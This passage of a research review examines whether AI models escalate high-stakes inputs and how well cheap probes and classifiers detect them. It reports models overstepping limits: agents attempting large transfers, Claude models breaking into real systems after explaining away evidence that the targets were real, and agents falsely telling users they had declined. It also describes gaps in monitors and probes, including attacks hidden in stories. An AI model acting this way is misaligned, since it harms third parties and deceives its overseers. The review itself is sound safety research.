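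The theorems do not cover a careless teacher, because they measure the student against the teacher. If the teacher makes a fatal error once in 10,000 inputs, a student that does equally badly has no regret. Plaut and colleagues therefore want high-stakes applications to have a teacher who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without one. The 2025 paper adds that a teacher may not always be available.

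The theorems also assume that the teacher follows a fixed policy, however often the student asks. Anthropic's testers became less reliable as the prompts accumulated, so each unnecessary question made the next answer worse. The teacher in the theorems also supplies an action, while a person at a confirmation prompt sees the student's proposal and only has to click "approve". For the house deposit, a bank could instead ask the buyer to phone the seller and type in the account number, so that the buyer cannot approve the wrong one out of habit.

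## Do models act more carefully when errors cost more?

On the first view, a student escalates high-stakes inputs because it weighs the severity of an error against its own confidence. If models already do this, a developer needs little beyond good estimates of both. Otherwise, something outside the student has to weigh them, flag the input or limit the damage.

Researchers have tested this both by stating in the prompt how serious an error would be and by leaving the model to work it out. In most of these experiments, the model can either answer or abstain, and abstaining would mean escalating in a student-teacher system.

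### Penalties stated in the prompt

In the RiskEval experiment, Wang and colleagues told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. A right answer earned one point, and abstaining earned none. The questions came from a set of school mathematics problems, GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions written by experts. Each model either abstained or gave an answer and its confidence in that answer.

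Abstention rates stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. Stated confidence did too, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right. The models erred in deciding whether to answer. On the hardest set, Gemini 3 Flash was 89% confident on average. At that confidence and a penalty of 100, answering has an expected loss of about 10 points (0.89 − 0.11 × 100), while abstaining loses nothing. At penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash made the choice with the higher expected score, given its stated confidence, on only 40% of these questions, and GPT-5-nano did so on 19%. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

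Wang and colleagues then used an outside rule to apply the right threshold to each stated confidence. On the hardest set, at penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. With points divided by 1 plus the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost exactly zero.

But even with the rule, no model scored above zero, which is what a program would get by abstaining on every question. The rule corrects the models' failure to weigh the penalty, but it still relies on their confidence, which was often far too high. One Qwen model's confidence averaged 94%, about 82 points above its accuracy.

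Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got similar results from 11 models with error penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and answered more than 10% wrongly. Models trained to reason at length did no better.

Other experiments found that models do respond to penalties, but not correctly. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions under several scoring schemes. The most extreme scheme gave nothing for a right answer and took away a point for a wrong one, so answering could never raise the score. On GPQA, the models still refused only 6% to 42% of the questions.

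The same models did well when Wu and colleagues removed the question and offered a pure gamble, such as picking one of four boxes, with the same points at stake. The models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently compare a gain with a loss, but mostly failed to do so when they also had to answer a question.

When wrong answers carried a large penalty, models scored better if separate calls answered the question, estimated the confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer. With one point for a right answer and a loss of eight for a wrong one, this raised the average score on GPQA from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt barely helped. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored much better with separate calls, though all of these GPQA averages were still worse than refusing every question. When the penalty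 was small, separate calls lowered the average score because the models still refused questions that were worth a guess.

### The offer to abstain and the price of an error

These studies offered abstention in different ways. Wang and colleagues' basic prompt asked for the model's best answer and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule. Wu and colleagues listed refusal as a numbered option with its own letter. A model might choose refusal because it is listed, regardless of the penalty for errors.

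*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) varied the two separately. The main tests gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and abstaining earned t points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above t. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the correct decision in the same way as raising Wang and colleagues' penalty from 1 to 9.

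At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the models' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it. A sentence that permitted abstention without stating a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

A high abstention rate under a severe penalty therefore doesn't show that a model took the penalty into account. Wu and colleagues' prompts with and without the scoring are also harder to compare, because only the prompt that stated the scoring offered the option of refusing.

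A flat rate can also be correct. A model that rightly expects to solve nearly every school mathematics problem should answer most of them at moderate penalties, so the hard question sets provide better evidence. A model that puts its chance of being right below 50% on almost every question should abstain at all of Moon's thresholds, and many decisions made with the extra line are consistent with this.

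Moon therefore also checked individual questions. If a model's confidence is fixed and it declines a question at a low threshold, it should also decline that question at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models' decisions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's confidence.

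Moon also told each model how likely its own candidate answer was to be right. On a measure where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04, compared with 0.18 when the prompt contained no question. As in Wu and colleagues' gamble, the models did better when given only the decision, but still did badly.

Larger models may respond more strongly to a stated penalty for errors. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a program that always abstains. Together, these results suggest that stating a penalty makes some models more cautious, but much less cautious than they should be.

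An outside rule is more predictable, but it needs good calibration data. Moon adjusted models' confidence using labeled answers from one collection of trivia questions, then applied a threshold of 0.75 to another collection. In one direction of this transfer, the rule did worse than always abstaining. This seriously limits the rule's use for escalation, because labeled examples of high-stakes inputs are scarce.

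### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues blame the usual training reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer. Their alternative, *Reinforced Hesitation*, gives −λ for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know".

They first trained a small model on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, it answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly and almost never abstained. With λ between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones, so it had learned to tell them apart. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything. On harder mathematics problems, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised its abstention rate from almost zero to 34%.

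Training a model with a fixed penalty for wrong answers can make it more cautious, but it then applies the same level of caution to every input. A student that handles both birthday cards and house deposits needs to be more careful with the deposits. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to make caution adjustable by training a single model with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 in random order and stating the current penalty in each prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points for models trained separately at each penalty. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the adjustable one. The adjustable model seems to have learned mostly a single level of caution, suited to the average penalty.

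A developer could keep several student models, each trained for one penalty, and send each input to one that is suitably cautious. That would require knowing the input's stakes first, which is what a stakes classifier determines.

Mohamadi and colleagues combined their models differently, sending each question to the most cautious model first, then passing any it abstained on to the next most cautious, and so on. On the mathematics problems, this got 90% of answers right with an average of 1.6 model calls, but wrong answers went back up to about 10%. That may be acceptable for a homework helper, but when a cautious student model abstains on a high-stakes input, the input should go to a more capable teacher model rather than a bolder student.

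Moon trained a model with 7 billion parameters to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered only 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, but 31% at the stricter threshold of 0.5. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But it answered 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, so a developer could not rely on its caution when users ask for brevity.

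### The price a model assumes

A model's willingness to act implies how much weight it gives to errors, even when nobody states how serious they are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this with records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save, served as a check. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

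To control how sure the model ought to be, the team told it in the prompt how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. For example, they might tell it that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The team then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, and above 100% for two other models, which means that those two would usually escalate even when certain to be right.

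Under the threshold formula, 1 − E/L, a threshold of 53% implies that a model treats an error as about twice as bad as escalating, and one of 91% implies about 11 times as bad. Two models from the same developer therefore differ fivefold in how heavily they weigh errors against escalating on the same kinds of task. Neither size nor model family predicted which models would be cautious. The team calculated one threshold for each model across all the tasks, so the results don't show whether any model was more careful with loans than with films.

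Averages also hid poor calibration on individual tasks. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments.

The team then told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

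| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen hardly benefited from being told how bad an error would be until it could also reason before choosing. Reasoning takes compute, which is a drawback for a student model meant to be cheap to run.

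Training worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the chance of error by its cost, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. Qwen then chose correctly almost every time, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film task, which they had left out of the training. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

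This is the best evidence that a student can learn to weigh costs, but it is a fairly easy case because the prompt supplied both numbers and the model only had to multiply them. A deployed student has to estimate its own accuracy and usually the cost too.

### Costs the model has to infer

In UtilityBench, a collection of 15,000 questions by Lei and colleagues, the model must infer how serious an error would be. Half of the questions come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so a model should refuse them.

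The stakes assigned to each question come from language models' comparisons of the questions. A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a score for each question, and the difference between two scores predicts how often judges will rank one question above the other. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, and a needless refusal loses 2. The overall utility score runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

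| Model | Right when an answer existed | Refused when it should | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of these four on answerable questions but had the lowest utility. It answered more often, which raised its utility in fields where the penalty for errors was small and lowered it where the penalty was large. Similarly, more reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points in four models but lowered the rate of justified refusals by 9 to 24 points, so utility did not reliably improve.

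These scores reflect general caution as well as attention to stakes. Half of the questions call for refusal, so a model that refuses often can do well without noticing which errors are serious. The ranking was fairly stable when the penalty for a needless refusal was between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially at 16 and above.

Comparing the prompts is a better test of whether thinking about consequences helps. For three of the four models that Lei and colleagues tested, a simple hint about refusing raised utility more than an instruction to assess the risk first. This fits Moon's finding that mentioning abstention has a larger effect than raising the penalty for an error.

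*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying harm alone. The researchers asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A rule scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it would bring the room, or whatever else needed fixing, to its normal state.

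The models' approval depended on the sign of the score but not its size. Among the 21 models with the most reliable measurements, approval jumped between scores of −1 and 0 but was flat on either side, so they approved very harmful actions about as often as mildly harmful ones. JEV, the small model from the grading and web security studies, also responded mainly to the sign.

Ignoring the size of the harm was not an error in this test, since the right answer depends only on whether an action helps. A damp room is also a minor harm. Still, if larger harms made these models more careful, they should have approved fewer actions at −3 than at −1.

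Dong and colleagues could also make models more or less willing to act, either by changing the models' internal activations or by training them on their own altered answers. Neither method significantly changed how well the models distinguished helpful actions from harmful ones. A developer can therefore adjust how cautious a model is overall, but making it cautious on the right inputs is a separate problem.

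### Agents that should stop

An agent's mistakes can change files, bookings and bank balances, so one might expect models to be more careful when they can act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should go ahead with one task, but in the other, that detail gives it a reason to refuse or ask for clarification.

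An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%. Unlike UtilityBench, this scoring doesn't reward indiscriminate caution.

On pairs in which the second version involved a high-stakes action, the models' pass rates ranged from 6.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 53.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The best model averaged 59.5% across all eight categories. Success at the tasks didn't predict restraint. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should do and 59% of those they should decline.

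In about half of the pairs, the agent's task was to change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file. In the rest, the task was only to provide information. If models took more care with actions that change the world, they should have refused more often in the first group. A judge model classified 63.0% of responses in the first group as refusals and 62.0% in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. Seven of the 17 models refused less often when the task would change something.

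This is only indirect evidence about stakes, because the two groups contain different tasks and many changes are easy to undo. But some individual failures involved large simulated losses. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only an insufficient balance stopped them. Seven canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it took the action or delivered the result and then told the user that it had declined.

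A model that stops may be reacting more to alarming words than to the facts. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports a test of agents working under a legal order to preserve documents. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time when the prompt described the order as an explicit risk, and 48% when the prompt described it factually. The test had only seven tasks.

### Evidence that a model explains away

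In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The stakes depended on whether the systems were real, because an action that is harmless in a simulation can damage a real business.

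In the most serious case, the model had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's steps included written reasoning that clearly concluded its surroundings were real.

Anthropic also replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to its most harmful plan. With clearer evidence, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the clearer evidence. It stopped using that route only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

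RiskEval found the same gap between what a model states and what it does, but in the incident the model also misread the evidence, so both its plan and its estimate of the stakes were wrong. The student makes the same kind of error when it takes a fraudster's email for a routine bill. A checker that relies on the model's reasoning could repeat the error. One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads that reasoning, and it would have missed this incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A stakes classifier should therefore judge the evidence directly rather than rely on the student's account of it.

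In another of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, a different model stopped when it realized that its target was real, although it usually carried on in replays. A third model recognized the target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and was much less likely to proceed when given clues that it had no authorization. The exercises told the models to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

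Newer models did better. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer two took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. GPT-6 Astra also caused far fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's office tasks.

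These improvements are encouraging, but the tests did not compare the same action at different stakes, so the newer models may be more careful regardless of the stakes. Most experiments that do vary a stated penalty used small open models or models from 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what the best current models can do.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would change only the stakes. Suppose a student model copies account numbers into bank transfers with a measured accuracy of 99.9%, and escalating costs $10. It should make transfers below $10,000 itself and escalate larger ones, because a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $10. Researchers could give it the same email many times with amounts from $50 to $5 million, and offer escalation in the same words each time.

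A student that weighs costs should start escalating transfers at around $10,000 and escalate all larger ones. A student that is only cautious would escalate at about the same rate for every amount. The researchers could then blur the account number until accuracy falls to 99%. The student that weighs costs should now start escalating at $1,000, which would show that it combines the cost of an error with its chance of making one.

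A second version would imply the price through the situation instead of stating it, as when someone asking for a cheese board mentions taking either phenelzine or a vitamin. A model that passed the first version but failed this one could still use the product rule if the costs came from an outside source, such as the bank's records. If it failed both, the developer would have to apply the rule outside the model or use one of the other three views. If a model passed both across many subjects, that would strongly support the first view, and a separate stakes classifier would add little.

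The test should also include long tasks. In its replays, Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A student might therefore escalate a large transfer correctly at the start of a session and miss an identical one an hour later.

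## How well do cheap classifiers recognize high stakes?

Models often fail to act on stakes even when a prompt states them, so a developer may prefer to use a separate stakes classifier. This helps only if the classifier can recognize high-stakes inputs with little compute. In the most direct test, McKenzie and colleagues trained activation probes to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences.

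### A probe on one layer

A language model represents every token at each layer as a list of numbers, called activations. The model in the main experiment, Llama-3.3-70B, has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token in each layer. The probes use only the activations from layer 31.

The team mostly used an *attention probe*, which learns two lists of 8,192 numbers, v and q. If a[s] stands for the activations of token s, the product v · a[s] measures how strongly that token suggests high stakes. The product q · a[s] determines the token's weight:

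w[s] = exp(q · a[s]) / (sum of exp(q · a[t]) over all tokens t).

The probe computes a weighted average of v · a[s] over all tokens, with weights that add up to 1, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. In one request, the word "jammer" strongly suggested high stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the request as low-stakes.

If the large model is already running, the probe adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, about a millionth of the roughly 16 billion needed by a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of similar probes, cautions that such figures leave out the resources needed to store and move the activations.

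GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. It first generated pairs of situations, such as students who discover that a factory is dumping chemical waste and students who lose interest in a composting project. It then wrote messages that people in those situations might send, in four languages and several tones. The team removed ambiguous messages and many that contained telltale words.

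The tests used six outside datasets: medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, agents using software tools, social media posts about mental health, and two sets of conversations built largely around harmful requests. The last two supplied about 70% of the test examples, so much of the test concerned people who want to do harm rather than people a wrong answer would harm.

### Good ranking, many misses

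A common measure of a classifier is its *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Classifier | Average AUROC on the six collections |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, asked directly | 0.929 |
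| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 |
| Probe on Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | 0.877 |

The main probe ranked about 11 of every 12 pairs correctly, almost as many as the full model. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse, so the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words.

But when McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of low-stakes inputs, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss many high-stakes inputs because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that flag half of the low-stakes inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a high-stakes input has to score above 99% of the low-stakes ones to be flagged.

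The probe caught far more at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%. A student that escalates a third of its traffic saves little money, so these rates make sense only if a medium-priced model checks the flagged inputs before they reach the teacher.

### What the test leaves out

GPT-4o also labeled the test data. It rated each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10, and the team discarded conversations rated 4 to 7 and those with low-confidence ratings. A deployed classifier has to handle the intermediate cases too, and will probably make more mistakes on them.

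The probe may also have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes rather than a more general concept. To check the labels, the main contributors rated 20 examples from each collection, with two raters per example. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the examples and with each other on 78%. On one set of harmful requests, which often required cultural knowledge, these figures fell to 75% and 58%. The raters disagreed about many conversations even after the team had removed those that looked ambiguous, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a miss rate.

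Half of the test examples were high-stakes. Such inputs are much rarer in real traffic, so nearly all flags there would be false alarms. But the harmless test examples were unusually hard, since many concerned medicine or came from conversations about harmful requests. A probe would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday requests, such as writing a birthday card.

The documented errors suggest that superficial features of a request can mislead the probes. The probe flagged a question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed. A high-stakes request sometimes scored lower when it included humor or reassuring words such as "responsible", or when it followed a harmless request about planning a holiday. Describing a wound as minor could also lower the score even when the situation was serious. Overall, the probes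 tended to underestimate the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels.

Other misses occurred because the conversation lacked the information needed to recognize the stakes. In the dataset of tool-using agents, for example, looking up a stock price seems routine, but it is high-stakes when a financial company's customers trade on the answer. Improving the probe would not have helped when the conversation didn't mention those customers.

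Adding only 32 labeled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used, half of them high-stakes, improved how well the probe ranked inputs. With more examples, it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B's direct judgments. This is encouraging for a hospital or a bank that can label its own data. But if one input in 10,000 is high-stakes, a developer would have to read about 160,000 random inputs to find the 16 high-stakes examples, so they would have to search for likely ones instead. That search may miss the same inputs that the probe misses.

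Such examples may also help only with the kind of harm they illustrate. The probe did unusually badly on the posts about mental health, and the team could not explain why. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* similarly found that a probe for rule-breaking worked on new scenarios but not on a different genre of rules.

### Which inputs should go to the second stage?

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with a larger model in a two-stage system. The probe scores every input, and the larger model also scores a fixed share of them, those the probe scored closest to the median. The system averages the two scores for these inputs and keeps the probe's score for the rest.

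In the test, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task reached about the same AUROC when it checked only the 40% of inputs nearest the median as when it checked all of them. The two classifiers make partly different mistakes, so averaging their scores corrects some of them.

However, the system sends the larger model only the inputs the probe is unsure about. If the probe gives a high-stakes input a very low score, that input never reaches the larger model, so the mistake isn't corrected. A student model that escalates only when its confidence is low has the same weakness.

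Selecting the inputs nearest the median score also works poorly outside a balanced test. When half of the inputs are high-stakes, the median roughly separates the two classes. But if only 100 of a million inputs are high-stakes and the larger model can check 50,000, the 50,000 nearest the median would almost all be harmless, and the inputs with the highest scores would go unchecked. McKenzie and colleagues wrote that they would not recommend this selection rule in a deployed system.

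A developer can instead send every input that scores above a low threshold to the larger model. With the same budget, the larger model would check the 50,000 highest-scoring inputs, which include the clear cases and many doubtful ones. This rule still misses any high-stakes input that the probe ranks below the top 5%, but it doesn't use the budget on inputs that the probe correctly scores as average.

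### Probes that screen real traffic

AI companies have developed such systems to detect misuse. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to recognize requests for help with biological weapons, and tested them on about 6,500 harmful ones. Their best low-compute probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked better, about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25% of the main model's compute.

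They also tested a two-stage system in which the first stage scores every input and passes those above a threshold to a large classifier. This took less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every input, with little loss of accuracy. Sometimes the system was slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. The team attributes this to the first stage screening out harmless inputs that the large classifier would have flagged. The first stage can't reduce misses, because the system treats every input below the threshold as harmless. The team warned that attackers could exploit this by making the first-stage model certain that a request is safe.

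*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that ran on real traffic. It combines a probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a second classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month-long trial that began in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as checking every exchange with a single larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1%.

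These figures measure compute and how often the probe flags exchanges, but not how many harmful ones it misses, because nobody determined how many of the 94.5% it let through were harmful. The evidence on misses comes from people paid to attack the system, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours.

A similar probe on an earlier model also did well on a fixed set of about 7,000 attacks. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This looks much better than the 43% detection rate for high stakes, although some attacks may have failed without the probe's help. The weapons probe also had a much narrower target, more training data, and access to the model's answer as well as the request. A developer who can list a few specific dangers may therefore get much better results from several narrow probes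 than from one general probe for high stakes.

Google DeepMind published more detailed miss rates in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed. The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same requests.

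| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that become harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that a model rewrote as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Share of harmless inputs flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
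| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe did about as well as the language model on plain requests, but it was about twice as likely to miss attacks that emerged gradually or were hidden in a story. High stakes can also emerge gradually, as when a patient mentions chest pain only after several messages about a sore ankle.

Long inputs caused an even larger failure in older designs. An attention probe that the team trained on short requests missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of those inside very long inputs. The selected probe avoids this by scoring windows of ten tokens and taking the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower the score. The average text length in the high-stakes test's six collections ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, so that test cannot show how its probe would handle a whole code repository or a day's correspondence.

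Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. A system that only escalates flagged inputs could set a lower threshold and miss fewer attacks. They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the 8% of inputs with intermediate scores. The pair made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Because the combined system accepts inputs with very low scores without a check, it still misses attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

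All of the DeepMind miss rates come from test sets. The results show that companies can run probes on large volumes of traffic at low cost, but they don't show how many dangerous inputs the probes miss in use.

### Assistants that route sensitive conversations

ChatGPT's safety router comes closer to escalating based on stakes, because it sends a conversation to another model instead of blocking it. The routing happens separately for each message, and any switch is temporary. OpenAI first announced the router for conversations with signs of acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that OpenAI had begun testing it on sensitive and emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that these topics cover far more conversations than the original plan did.

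None of these announcements gives a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to the default model reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. That figure measures how well the model answers such messages, not how often the router misses them.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test of a related safeguard, the crisis-line banner that OpenAI's consumer health product can display. They wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The banner appeared for only four of the descriptions and was absent from all 160 responses to the other ten.

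The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, even though having a method in mind signals a more severe risk. For one patient who mentioned a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger. The test shows that a deployed safeguard can miss explicit signs of high stakes when irrelevant details surround them. It does not show whether a cheap classifier or something else failed, because how the safeguard works is not public.

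### How often chatbots underrate emergencies

In the medical part of the same study, which has attracted more attention, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health to rate 60 written cases on a four-level scale, from monitoring symptoms at home to going to an emergency department immediately. It underrated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. But these responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma. In a separate test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, it never underrated the urgency in 128 responses.

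In the asthma case, the model identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide as a sign of failing breathing but wrongly concluded that it did not prove an immediate danger.

The measured rate of underrated emergencies also depends on the format of the test. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergencies to six leading models. With the original prompts, which required a letter from A to D, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses. When the cases were written like patient messages, the rate was 21% with a required letter and 50% with free answers. All the free answers that counted as errors recommended same-day care, which is one level below an emergency on the scale.

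*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 112 psychiatric cases, a quarter of them emergencies. The chatbots underrated the emergency in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), and reported high confidence in all 23. Since 96% of their confidence ratings were high, a rule that escalated only uncertain answers would have caught none of these misses and hardly any other errors.

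The results are much better if a stakes classifier sends both emergencies and urgent cases to the teacher, because it then doesn't have to distinguish between them. All 23 missed emergencies received the next rating down, which recommends care within 24 to 48 hours. A system that escalated every case with that rating or higher would have caught all 415 emergencies. It would also have escalated all the cases that truly needed care within 24 to 48 hours, about 80% of those needing care within a week, and at most a tenth of the routine ones. The same rule would have caught all 33 emergencies that ChatGPT Health underrated.

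A lower threshold may not be enough for every kind of emergency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three newer chatbots on 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The study classed one of ChatGPT's errors, three of Gemini's and five of Grok's as severe. A classifier that makes severe errors may rank some emergencies alongside routine cases.

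Unlike the reports on deployed routers, these studies measured misses directly. But they used large chatbots, which need far more compute than a probe. Their written cases also supplied the relevant facts, and a typical message in the psychiatric test was more than 500 words long. A real patient may send a single line that omits the most important symptom.

### Nobody has tested a small distilled student

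In a student-teacher system, the probe would read the student's activations. Running Llama-3.3-70B just to get better activations would use up most of the compute the student saves. The second view therefore depends on how well a small student represents high stakes, and no published study appears to have tested this on a student distilled from a more capable teacher.

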